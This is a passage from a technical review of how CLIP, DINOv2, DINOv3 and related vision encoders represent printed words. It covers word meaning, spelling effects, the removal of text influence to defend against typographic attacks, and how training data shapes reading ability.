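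The same uncertainty affects a second test, in which Vennam and colleagues compared CLIP with the language model Llama 3 on 1,000 image captions. For each model, they computed how similar every caption is to every other, then measured how well the two sets of similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP's text encoder scored 0.23, and its image encoder scored between 0.13 and 0.27 on captions rendered as images, depending on the font. Jumbled and enciphered captions scored at most 0.07. But two captions that share words such as "surfboard" and "wave" would probably have similar representations in any model that can identify those words.

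### How much apparent meaning is spelling?

To separate these possibilities, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, designed a dataset of synonym pairs, which share a meaning but look different, and paronym pairs, which look alike but differ in meaning. They traced both kinds of pairs through the layers and measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary. In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose. Most of that improvement came from telling similar spellings apart, and meanings separated clearly only in the final block.

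Better spelling can look like better understanding if a test checks only whether a word is closer to its synonym or to a similarly spelled word. Suppose that at an early layer "torch" has a similarity of 0.95 to "touch" and 0.40 to "flashlight", and that at a later layer the first value drops to 0.45 while the second stays the same. If the similarities for other words vary around these values, the synonym will be closer fairly often at the later layer. The test would then show a large improvement, although the synonyms have not moved any closer together.

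Karki and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a photograph. For 90 object names, they found an unrelated word one edit away, such as "noose" for "goose" or "house" for "horse". They rendered both words and compared each with photographs of the object:

$$\Delta = \cos(\text{name},\ \text{photograph}) - \cos(\text{distractor},\ \text{photograph})$$

A picture of a goose shares no letters with either word, so an encoder that only distinguished "goose" from "noose" would be equally likely to place either word closer to the picture. For such an encoder, Δ should average about zero over many pairs.

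In CLIP's early and middle layers, the two similarities were about equal. In the deepest layers both dropped, but the similarity to the correct word dropped less, so a growing gap opened between them. The billion-parameter Web-DINO model and a masked autoencoder of similar size showed no such gap. This is good evidence that CLIP's last layers link particular words to particular objects.

Karki and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on rendered names, and the reverse. If a classifier trained on photographs of horses also recognises the word "horse", the encoder must represent the two in a partly similar way. In CLIP, this transfer began to improve noticeably only in the last tenth of the network, well after classifiers could recognise photographs and words separately. With Web-DINO and the masked autoencoder, transfer again stayed near chance even though both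 models recognised photographs and words well, which shows that an encoder can identify a word without connecting it to the thing it names.

The two studies agree about where meaning appears. Wang and Ma's design shows how strongly spelling affects comparisons between words, while the photograph test shows that spelling can't account for everything in the last layers. Measurements by Gjølbye and colleagues support both conclusions, showing that meaning affects CLIP's vectors but similar spelling affects them much more. In CLIP-B, the average similarity between one-edit words such as "torch" and "touch" is 5.5 standard deviations above that of a typical pair of words, compared with 1.8 for synonyms. In 150 triples of a word, a one-edit variant and a synonym, the synonym was closer to the word than the variant was in only 13.

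Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the link between written words and objects appears late in CLIP-B. For each rendered class name, they ranked 1,000 ImageNet classes by how similar their photographs were to it. The right class was among the top ten for 5.5% of names at the eleventh of the model's twelve layers, and for 85.5% at the twelfth.

In another test, Karki and colleagues rendered phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana" and matched them to pictures of fruit. CLIP's last layers did better than chance on number, size and direction, in that order, but absolute accuracy was low on all three.

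### Word meaning without captions

Until October 2026, the evidence suggested that encoders trained only on images learn little or nothing about what words mean. Gjølbye and colleagues then found that the two largest DINOv3 models group rendered words by meaning. For each of 60 countries, they checked whether the capital was among the ten items nearest to the country's name, out of the 1,560 other items in the vocabulary, and they did the same for 150 pairs of synonyms. They also measured how many of a noun's ten nearest neighbours share its category, such as animals or food, and how many of a brand's ten nearest neighbours share its industry. The last column gives the results of testing class names against photographs.

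| Model | Capital found | Synonym found | Noun neighbours in same category | Brand neighbours in same industry | Named object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 0% | 0% | 18% | 16% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 2% | 1% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 1% | 18% | 17% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3-B | 0% | 0% | 19% | 18% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-L | 12% | 1% | 22% | 24% | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% | 27% | 35% | 64.5% |
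| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% | 31% | 33% | 32.5% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% | 30% | 34% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 18% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 63.0% |
| Untrained Base model | 2% | 1% | 18% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Chance | 0.6% | 0.6% | 16% | 16% | 1.0% |

In DINOv3-H, the nearest neighbours of "germany" are "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss", in that order. In DINOv2-G, they are "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken". On capitals, DINOv3 scores 60% and CLIP-B scores 55%, a difference of only three countries, which is too small to show that DINOv3 is better. The difference between DINOv3 and DINOv2 is far too large to be chance.

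Results for synonyms are much weaker. Even CLIP-B finds only 20% of them, compared with 69% to 74% for the Qwen3 text encoders. No vision model placed words reliably closer to their synonyms than to their antonyms, so "brave" may be as close to "cowardly" as to "bold". These encoders apparently capture shared topic more easily than shared meaning.

DINOv3's few successes with synonyms were mostly with concrete words. Gjølbye and colleagues divided the 150 words into 75 concrete and 75 abstract ones and counted a success if a search with either synonym found the other. DINOv3-H succeeded for 14 concrete words and 3 abstract ones, and DINOv3-7B for 17 and 5. CLIP-B succeeded for 15 concrete words and 17 abstract ones. This would make sense if DINOv3 learned meanings largely from what appears around the words in photographs, while captions gave CLIP information about abstract words as well.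 But the counts are small, and the researchers consider it unresolved how DINOv3 learned word meanings.

### Could similar spelling explain the groups?

Related words sometimes look alike, as "france" and "french" do, so a model could find related words by comparing letters. To check for this, Gjølbye and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of letters A and B in two words:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

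Letter overlap is the number of letters two words share divided by the number of different letters in the two words combined. "Germany" and "berlin" share e, r and n out of ten different letters, an overlap of 0.30, while "torch" and "touch" share four out of six, or 0.67. For each kind of meaning relation, related pairs had an average overlap at most 0.0125 higher than random pairs of the same lengths. The researchers excluded related forms of the same word from the meaning pairs.

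The categories need a different control, because animal names, for example, might have typical endings or lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues sorted the nouns into four groups by their letter sequences, with exactly 16 words from each of the six categories in every group, so knowing a word's spelling group doesn't help predict its category. When the search for neighbours was limited to one spelling group, DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B still grouped words by meaning better than the untrained network.

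The researchers also shuffled the category labels among words of similar length 2,000 times. DINOv3-H, DINOv3-7B, CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B scored higher with the real labels than with any of the shuffled ones. On nouns and brands, the untrained network also scored slightly higher with the real labels than with most of the shuffled ones, so some relation between form and category remained. This makes the untrained network's 18% a better baseline than the 16% expected by chance. At the final layer, the untrained network found only one of the 60 capitals, while the two largest DINOv3 models found 36 each, so this small remaining relation can't explain their scores.

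### Words and the objects they name

A network could place "tiger" near "lion" without connecting either word to an animal, for example because the two words often appear on the same posters. The last column of the table shows the results of a test of whether words are connected to pictures of what they name. Gjølbye and colleagues averaged the vectors of up to 50 photographs for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes and subtracted the average over all classes. They then compared the resulting class vectors with the word directions of 200 class names, without training anything to translate between words and pictures.

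DINOv3-H ranked the right class first out of 1,000 for more than half of the names. The average cosine similarity between a name and its class was 0.234 for DINOv3-H, 0.237 for CLIP-B, and between −0.002 and 0.001 for the three DINOv2 models. Using only photographs in which a text detector found nothing barely changed the figure for DINOv3-H (0.230), so the model links the written name to the object's appearance rather than to copies of the name in the photographs.

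DINOv3-7B was much weaker on this test, with a similarity of 0.120, although it was as good as DINOv3-H at grouping words. This is surprising because Meta trained DINOv3-H to imitate the larger model, and Gjølbye and colleagues have no explanation for it. A single test of word meaning can therefore give a misleading impression of an encoder. SigLIP2-B, for example, finds few capitals but connects names to objects about as well as DINOv3-H.

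Karki and colleagues found a similar connection in the largest Web-DINO model, which has 7 billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. They tested classifiers and similarities on a different family of networks, so the finding is less likely to depend on DINOv3's particular images or on one way of measuring word directions.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether encoders combine the meanings of two clues printed together, such as "input" and "sound", which jointly suggest "microphone". "Sound" alone could also suggest a speaker, and "input" alone could suggest a camera. Across 96 such items, only CLIP-B showed a clear contribution from both clues. In DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, the more specific clue seemed to help but the broader one did not. The findings therefore concern associations between single words, and don't show that DINOv3 can combine words into a description.

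### Why DINOv2 is useful for studying presence

Much of CLIP's response to printed text depends on which word is printed. Teker and colleagues compared CLIP's vectors for plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Putting different words on coloured images separated their vectors much more than giving different ink colours to images of words. A direction that seems to detect text in CLIP could therefore be a mixture of directions for many words, and a researcher would have to rule this out before calling the direction a presence feature. The same now applies to the largest DINOv3 models.

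In every test, Gjølbye and colleagues found about as much word meaning in DINOv2 as in a network with random weights. DINOv2-G represents synonyms as 0.33 standard deviations more similar, on average, than a typical pair of words, the same as the untrained network. A DINOv2 direction that responds to signs, labels and book covers is therefore unlikely to be responding to what the words mean.

A text feature in DINOv2 could still depend on letter shapes, strokes or the objects that carry writing, so the controls for unreadable text and blank signs are still needed. The tests covered only the class token and a vocabulary of lowercase words and names. DINOv2 might link a few very common signs, such as "STOP", to the places where they appear, and its patch tokens might contain more information about words than its class token does. A researcher who finds a text feature in the patch tokens can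 test both possibilities by comparing its response to common words, rare words and pseudowords printed in the same place.

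## Removing text from the representation

Probes can show that an encoder's vector contains information about both a printed word and the object behind it, but not whether the encoder represents the two separately. A better test is to remove the information about one of them. If a researcher removes the information about the word "goose" printed over a cat, and the encoder still recognises the cat, then at least some of the information about the word and the cat must be in different parts of the representation.

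Researchers have tried removing three kinds of CLIP components that could represent text: directions in the final vector, latents in a sparse dictionary, and attention heads.

### Projections that keep or discard spelling

In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that maps CLIP's final 512-entry vectors into a smaller space. They trained one version to discard spelling ("forget to spell") and another to keep it ("learn to spell"). The training data combined ImageNet photographs and their category names with random words and strings, printed both on a white background and on the photographs.

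The "forget" version learns to match a photograph with a printed string to the same photograph without it, and to the object's category. It also learns to avoid matches that depend on the string. The "learn" version does the opposite. In both, an extra term in the loss keeps W close to orthogonal:

$$\mathcal{R}(W) = \|I - WW^{\top}\|$$

This term is zero when the rows of W have length one and are perpendicular to each other. W can then drop directions but can't stretch the ones it keeps. Removing the term lowered the "forget" version's ImageNet accuracy from 50.4% to 12.9%.

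| Task | Original CLIP (512 entries) | Forget to spell (256) | Learn to spell (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a photograph to its category | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Same, with a string printed on the photograph | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Match an image of a word to the word as text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Match an image of a random string to the string as text | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| Match a photograph with a printed word to an image of that word | 98.9% | 9.1% | 99.6% |

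The "learn" version reads better than the original with an eighth of the entries, but it can barely recognise objects. This is partly because its training penalised some of the matches that depend on the object. However, a version trained on one reading task, without any penalty for recognising objects, still reached only 1.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The directions that CLIP uses for spelling therefore seem to carry little information about objects.

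The "forget" version separates the two less cleanly, since it loses 6.4 points on ordinary photographs. It also keeps some information about spelling. In the last row of the table, it picks the right word out of about 20,000 in 9.1% of cases, roughly 1,800 times as often as guessing. The projection seems to have broken the link between images of words and CLIP's text encoder more thoroughly than it removed information about spelling.

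### Suppressing latents

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked with a dictionary of 49,152 latents for the last layer of a small CLIP model. They compared ordinary photographs with copies that had a misleading word added, and selected every latent j whose average activation $f_j$ was clearly higher on the copies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{no text}}[f_j] + 1$$

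They also added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. They set the resulting 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero.

The suppression raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on the 180 photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected, mostly of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. On two other sets of attacked images, accuracy rose from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points. Combining the suppression with Defense-Prefix, the learned caption token mentioned earlier, raised accuracy on the sticky-note photographs to 88%, so neither method alone had removed all of the text's influence.

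The selection rule probably favours latents that respond to many words. If the added words came evenly from 100 category names, a latent that responded only to "tiger" would be active on about one copy in 100 and would need an average activation above 100 on those images to pass. That is very high, since Joseph and colleagues found that raising a latent above 150 had no further effect on CLIP's output. A latent that responded to every word would need an average of only about 1. The suppressed set may therefore include latents that respond to the presence of any text, although the similarity rule could have added latents for particular words. The researchers measured only object recognition, so it is unclear which kind mattered.

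### Switching off heads

Dyslexify, a defence by Hufe and colleagues, removes attention heads. They ranked the heads by the share of each head's attention that falls on text, then considered them one at a time from the top. They skipped any head whose removal didn't improve accuracy on attacked images, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or after too many skips in a row. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its contributions to the patch tokens in place.

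| CLIP model | Heads removed | ImageNet-100 with text, before | After | Change on ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | +0.6 points |
| Large | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | −0.2 points |
| Huge | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | −0.3 points |
| Giant | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | −0.7 points |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 points |

The paper reports its best gain on these images as "22.06%", meaning 22.06 percentage points. This is a 47% increase over the Giant model's original accuracy.

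The procedure stops before the loss on ImageNet-100's training images exceeds one point, so small losses on that dataset are to be expected. Food-101 and a set of aircraft photographs are better tests, since Hufe and colleagues didn't use them to choose heads. On these, the Large model lost 1.2 and 1.7 points, and the other models lost less than one point. The method also worked on a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%.

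Removing the heads does not eliminate all of the text's influence. In every model, blurring the printed names restored more accuracy than removing the heads did. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.6 points in four models, but 10.8 points in Giant, where much of the text's influence must reach the class token by some other route.

### A dial between the patches and the class token

Switching a head off shows only what happens without it. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention to itself, varies a head's influence gradually. If α is the fixed weight, the patches share the rest in their original proportions:

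$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_{k} a_k}$$

Here $a_t$ is the original weight on patch t, and the sum is over all the patches. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the class token, 0.3 on the patches with the word and 0.1 on the other patches. Setting α to 0.8 halves the weight on the word to 0.15, while setting α to 0 raises that weight to 0.75. At α = 1 the head copies nothing from the patches. The ratio between the weights on the word and the other patches stays at three to one unless α is 1, so α controls how much the head copies from the image but not how the weight is divided among the patches.

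Raising α in the selected heads gradually weakened the attacks, and lowering it gradually strengthened them. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the equation and the main text agree with the description here.) These gradual effects are good evidence that the selected heads carry the printed word to the class token.

### Reweighting and gating

Liu and colleagues used the same adjustable parameter, α, in their November 2026 defence and set it to 1 in the heads they selected. Their gated version sets α to 1 only when a head's output for an image is unusually large. The table compares the interventions on the sticky-note photographs.

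| Intervention | Model | Before | After | Change on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Materzyńska and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | 49.4% | 77.2% | −6.4 points |
| Latent suppression (Joseph and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | 54% | 79% | −0.7 points |
| Head removal (Hufe and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 53.9% | 85.0% | +0.6 points |
| Reweighting (Liu and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 86.2% | −0.4 points |
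| Gated reweighting (Liu and colleagues) | ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 85.0% | −0.3 points |
| Reweighting (Liu and colleagues) | ViT-H/14 | 39.4% | 86.2% | −0.5 points |
| Gated reweighting (Liu and colleagues) | ViT-H/14 | 39.4% | 77.5% | +0.1 points |

The last column uses all 1,000 ImageNet categories for the first two rows and 100 categories for the rest. The "46.9%" in the paper's abstract is the gain for ViT-H/14 without gating, again in percentage points, and its accuracy more than doubled.

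That gain also depends on which photographs they counted. In July, Liu and colleagues reported a starting accuracy of 46.1% for the same model on the same collection. The two figures are consistent if the model classified 83 of 180 photographs correctly in July, and they left out 20 of those 83 in November, presumably because those 20 had no misleading note. The model would then have started with 63 of 160 correct in November. An improvement of 75 photographs is a gain of 46.9 percentage points with 160 photographs but 41.7 with 180. The effect is large either way, but small differences between the methods in the table mean little.

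Removing heads can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to text, so the November paper includes a control. For each model, Liu and colleagues removed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as their selected set. On photographs edited to contain misleading text, removing the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, although by only 0.2 points in the largest. On ordinary photographs, removing the random sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, much more than removing the selected heads did.

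The selected heads are therefore unusually important for text and unusually unimportant for objects. They still help somewhat on images with no added text, since the largest model lost accuracy on those images without gating. The evidence is strong that CLIP's class token receives much of its information about text and objects through different heads.

### What the encoder can still read

Better object recognition shows that the text no longer overrides the object, but the final vector may still contain the word. Hufe and colleagues tested this with IIIT5K, a collection of cropped photographs of words. CLIP had to choose the right word from a list of 50 or 1,000.

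| CLIP model | 50 words, before | After removing heads | 1,000 words, before | After removing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| Large | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| Huge | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Giant | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

Guessing would be right 2% of the time with 50 words and 0.1% with 1,000, so all the models can still read. Huge keeps about four fifths of its accuracy on the 50-word list. Reading is probably easier here than in an attack because the word fills the picture and no object competes with it. Still, these results show that removing the heads weakens text in CLIP, enough for the object to determine the prediction more often, but does not delete it. Liu and colleagues left the effect on reading for future work.

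### Text in the patch tokens

Dyslexify changes only the class token, while many vision-language models receive the patch tokens. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) gives direct evidence that patch tokens carry text to the language model. It tests a model trained to read "squint text", which people can read but most models miss. Just before the tokens entered the language model, the researchers replaced those covering the letters and a margin around them with the average of the picture's other tokens. Reading accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. When they replaced the same number of tokens elsewhere, accuracy was 91.0%.

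The remaining 71.5% is surprising, because the replacement covered 38% of the picture's tokens on average. The encoder may already have copied information about the letters to other tokens. The identical replacement tokens may also have formed a rough outline of the letters, which the language model could read.

In July, Liu and colleagues also tried to remove text from the patch tokens by setting the output of selected heads to zero in seven vision-language models. They did this for every token because the encoders in such models often have no class token. They chose the heads by their effect on the top-left token, which they expected to substitute for the class token. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text.

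Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen3-VL models and 1.5 to 1.7 points in the Gemma 3 models, but by at most 0.2 points in InternVL3.5. In CLIP, choosing heads the same way had raised accuracy by 19.3 points on the edited photographs. For one Gemma model, the November paper adds a comparison with a random set of heads. On the easiest questions, the selected heads raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%, and the random set raised it to 51.8%. The selected heads did clearly better than the random set only on the hardest questions.

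One likely reason is that heads matter less when the text doesn't have to reach a class token. The patches under a word receive its pixels directly, and each layer adds to the token, so switching off heads in the last fifth of the network leaves everything that earlier layers added. The top left token may also have been a poor choice for identifying which heads to switch off. Either way, text is not as cleanly separated in these models' patch tokens as it is in CLIP's class token.

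Removal may work better inside the language model. When Steinberg and Gal suppressed reading, some models could still count and reason about space. According to a summary in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), counting improved by up to 6.9 points. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) switches off heads that help Qwen2-VL-2B both read and retrieve text, then checks whether the model can still judge which objects are present. A comparison with 20 random sets of heads suggests that the selected heads are not simply important for vision in general. Adding the question "Is there any writing in this picture?" to such a check would also test whether the model can still tell that text is present.

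### The missing double test

These interventions all separate text from objects, but they don't show whether the encoder represents the presence of text separately from its spelling. Object accuracy would be much the same whether a feature for "this image contains writing" was removed along with the words or left intact.

A double test would settle more. The researcher would remove the presence signal and check whether the encoder can still identify words, then restore it, remove spelling and check whether the encoder can still detect text. If **p** is a presence direction of length one and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the differences between words, the two edited vectors are

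$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{no presence}} = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{no spelling}} = \mathbf{z} - UU^{\top}\mathbf{z}$$

In the two-entry example used earlier, if a photograph without text is at (0, 0), printing "cat" on it moves it to (0.8, 0.6) and printing "dog" moves it to (0.8, −0.6). Removing the first entry leaves the words at (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), so a probe can still tell them apart. A linear probe can no longer detect whether text is present, because the photograph without text lies exactly between the two words. A non-linear probe still could, by measuring the distance from (0, 0). Removing the second entry instead puts both words at (0.8, 0), where they are identical but easy to distinguish from the photograph without text.

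But an encoder that only detects particular words can produce a similar result. Suppose it has one entry for each of three words, so that "cat" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "piano" is (0, 0, 1). Removing the difference between "cat" and "dog" moves both to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which a probe can still distinguish from no text. Information about the presence of text seems to survive the removal, even though this encoder has no separate feature for it. But the probe gives "piano" the same score as a photograph without text. If the encoder had a real presence feature, the probe would detect "piano" too.

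A test of whether text has been removed needs words that the researcher did not use to find the directions or train the probe. Because new words share letters with old ones, the test should also include unfamiliar scripts and invented letters. The researcher should train new probes after each removal, since an old probe may fail only because it relied on a deleted direction. Removing the same number of random directions and checking object recognition would help rule out general damage to the representation.

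No published study seems to have done both halves. Steinberg and Gal come close to the first, but they don't report whether a model that can no longer read text can still detect its presence.

Materzyńska and colleagues generated images by adjusting each one until CLIP's vector for it matched the vector for a given word or string, with both vectors passed through one of the projections. With the "forget to spell" projection, text-recognition software found the requested letters in almost none of the images. When the target was a random string, the images still contained marks that looked like writing, though they looked less like the Latin alphabet. This is only a hint, but it would make sense if the projection removed most of the spelling and kept something about the presence or look of text.

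It is weak evidence, because the image generator may produce such marks whenever it has no object to draw. The projection is also poorly suited to the double test. Its training rewards similar vectors for a photograph with and without a printed string, which pushes it to remove information about whether text is present as well as how it is spelled. A better projection would remove only the differences between words printed on the same photograph. The images that Gjølbye and colleagues made would suit this well, and the procedure doesn't need a text encoder, so it would also work on DINOv2.

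## How training shapes what encoders register about text

CLIP recognizes text in images far better than DINOv2, but the two differ in several ways that could explain this. CLIP was trained with captions and on more images, and those images probably contained more text. Comparing the released models can't show how much each difference matters, so several groups have trained new encoders that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect.

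### How often captions repeat the text

Captions can teach an encoder to read only if they contain words that are visible in the images. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measures how often this happens in LAION-2B, the two billion image-caption pairs behind many OpenCLIP models. The researchers ran text-recognition software on every image and computed the share of each caption's words that also appear in the picture:

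$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{|\text{caption words}\cap\text{image words}|}{|\text{caption words}|}$$

If a tin labelled "garden peas" has the caption "fresh garden peas in tin", the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 61% of those, or a third of the whole collection, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words matched a word in the image exactly, and 30% matched at least approximately. The software can misread letters, so the true figure is probably between the two. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and Lipton, 2023) reports a similar result, estimating from a hand-checked sample of only 500 images that nearly 40% of LAION's images contain text that overlaps significantly with the caption.

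CLIP helped to produce this repetition, because LAION's creators kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar enough. Removing the text from images that had it lowered their average similarity to their captions from 0.336 to 0.297. Removing regions that matched the position of text in other images lowered it only to 0.326. A filter based on CLIP is therefore more likely to keep pairs whose captions repeat the text in the image. In CC12M, a collection built without CLIP, only 17% of caption words exactly or approximately matched text in the image.

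### Text in images without text in captions

In the same study, the researchers trained models on subsets of LAION to test the effect of the repetition. The most informative results come from BLIP, another model that learns from captioned images. They trained it on three million pairs at a time, then fine-tuned it on several tasks, including TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, and TextCaps, which here involves finding the photograph that matches a caption mentioning its text.

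| Training pairs | TextVQA accuracy | Right photograph found (TextCaps) |
|---|---|---|
| No text detected in the image | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Text in the image, none repeated in the caption | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Text in the image, at least 30% of caption words repeat it | 19.3% | 67.3% |
| Random pairs | 15.4% | 56.3% |

Text in the training images made almost no difference to TextVQA scores unless the captions repeated it. This fits CLIP's training objective, which rewards an encoder only for recording what helps match an image to its caption. However, the subsets may differ in other ways. The researchers found that captions are more likely to repeat large text, so the images in the second row probably had smaller lettering, which is harder to learn from.

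Training on captions that repeat the text in their images also weakens object recognition. Small CLIP models trained on three million random image-caption pairs recognised 13.1% of ImageNet photographs. Models trained only on images with text recognised 13.2% when the captions repeated none of that text, but 2.9% when at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the image. When a caption mostly copies the text in an image, the model can match the two without recognising the object.

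The researchers also trained a CLIP model on 107 million pairs with no detected text in the images. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet. The average similarity it gave between an image of a word and the same word as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The lower value suggests the model reads much less well. But models differ in how similar they make images and texts in general, so a better measure would subtract the average similarity to the wrong words.

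### When reading appears

CLIP doesn't learn to read immediately, even when its training data contains plenty of repeated text. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained Base-size CLIP models on DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion image-text pairs, and saved 32 versions of each model during training. To test reading, they used an image generator to draw 3,000 captions as pictures of text, then checked whether each picture's vector was closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other 2,999.

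The models did little better than guessing on text until they had processed about 200 million training examples, and then improved abruptly. The jump came at about the same point whether training ran for 256 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion examples. Object recognition, by contrast, improved steadily from the start.

The change inside the network may be more gradual than it looks, because a picture counts as a success only if it is more similar to its own caption than to every other one. Suppose the similarities follow a bell curve and the right caption scores, on average, d standard deviations higher than the wrong ones. With 3,000 captions, the success rate is about 1% when d is 1, 7% when d is 2, and 67% when d is 4. Steady growth in d would therefore keep the success rate nearly flat for a long time before it rose steeply.

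Park and colleagues also tested 114 public CLIP models and found that the ability to read text tends to appear once ImageNet accuracy reaches about 40%, though this is only a correlation. The model trained without detected text passed 50% on ImageNet but apparently read poorly, so better object recognition alone doesn't seem to be enough for reading.

The ability to match a picture of a caption to a photograph of the scene it describes appeared later still. The Base model ended above 70% when matching pictures of text to captions, but at only about 10% when matching them to photographs, where a Large model reached about 20%. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective never directly compares two images, which may be why this ability develops slowly.

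### The same images with and without captions

To isolate the effect of captions, *Data or Language Supervision* compares two Base-size encoders trained on the same 10 million images for the same number of passes. One learned from images and captions using CLIP's method, and the other learned from the images alone using DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. With a linear probe, they recognised ImageNet objects almost equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), so a difference in how well they read text is unlikely to reflect a difference in general quality.

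The researchers then attached each encoder to a language model, trained both combinations the same way and asked them multiple-choice questions about images. On two sets of questions about text in images, the CLIP version averaged 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. The two were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts.

This is good evidence that captions help an encoder learn to read text in photographs and on book covers. The size of the effect may be different for DINOv2, because the original DINO lacks DINOv2's patch-level loss, which rewards representing lettering. Both encoders scored only about 33% on documents and charts, so those questions may have been too hard for either to show an advantage.

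The exact form of caption training seems to matter less. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, or CLIP's text encoder with a pretrained language model, slightly lowered the average score across all questions.

### Image-only training at a larger scale

Ten million images is a small number by current standards, and the advantage of captions shrinks with scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and image-only models on the same two billion web images. The image-only models were Web-DINO, which uses DINOv2's method, and Web-MAE, which reconstructs missing patches. They also trained some Web-DINO models on ImageNet alone.

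For each encoder, a language model was trained to answer questions from the encoder's output while the encoder stayed frozen. The table gives the average score on four tests that involve reading text, charts and documents.

| Parameters in the encoder | CLIP | Web-DINO | Web-MAE | Web-DINO, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.5 | 23.3 | 26.5 | 20.3 |
| 2 billion | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 20.6 |
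| 3 billion | 36.8 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 20.6 |
| 5 billion | 34.9 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| 7 billion | 35.3 | 31.4 | not trained | not trained |

Web-DINO models read text better as they got larger, but CLIP models did not. Training the largest Web-DINO model on eight billion examples instead of two billion also raised its score to 39.4, closing the gap with a CLIP model of the same size. Models can therefore learn to read without captions, although captions let smaller models learn with less training.

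The last column shows that a larger model helps only when the training images are suitable. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of single objects, and a model five times larger learned almost nothing more about text from it. The largest released DINOv2 model scored 21.2, close to the models trained on ImageNet, even though it received higher-resolution images than the others.

Web-MAE outscored Web-DINO at every size where both exist, so the choice of image-only method also matters. Web-MAE may do better because reconstructing pixels requires the network to keep the exact shape of strokes.

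### Choosing images that contain text

Web images differ from ImageNet in many ways besides containing more text. To test whether the text matters, Fan and colleagues filtered the images with a small vision-language model. They kept 50.3% of the images when they asked the model "Does this image contain any readable text?" and only 1.3% when they asked a stricter question about charts, tables and documents with readable text.

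They then trained a two-billion-parameter Web-DINO model on each set. Every model processed two billion examples, so training on the strictest selection used each image roughly 77 times.

| Model and training images | ChartQA | DocVQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 32.8 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 23.3 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.8 |
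| Web-DINO, images with readable text | 31.4 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents only | 47.5 | 32.0 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 40.4 |

Training on images selected for readable text raised the average by 6.4 points, more than the 4.6 points gained by enlarging the model from two to seven billion parameters on unfiltered images. The model trained on the strictest selection beat CLIP, but mostly on charts and documents, the kinds of images the filter selected. CLIP still scored higher on OCRBench, a broader test of reading.

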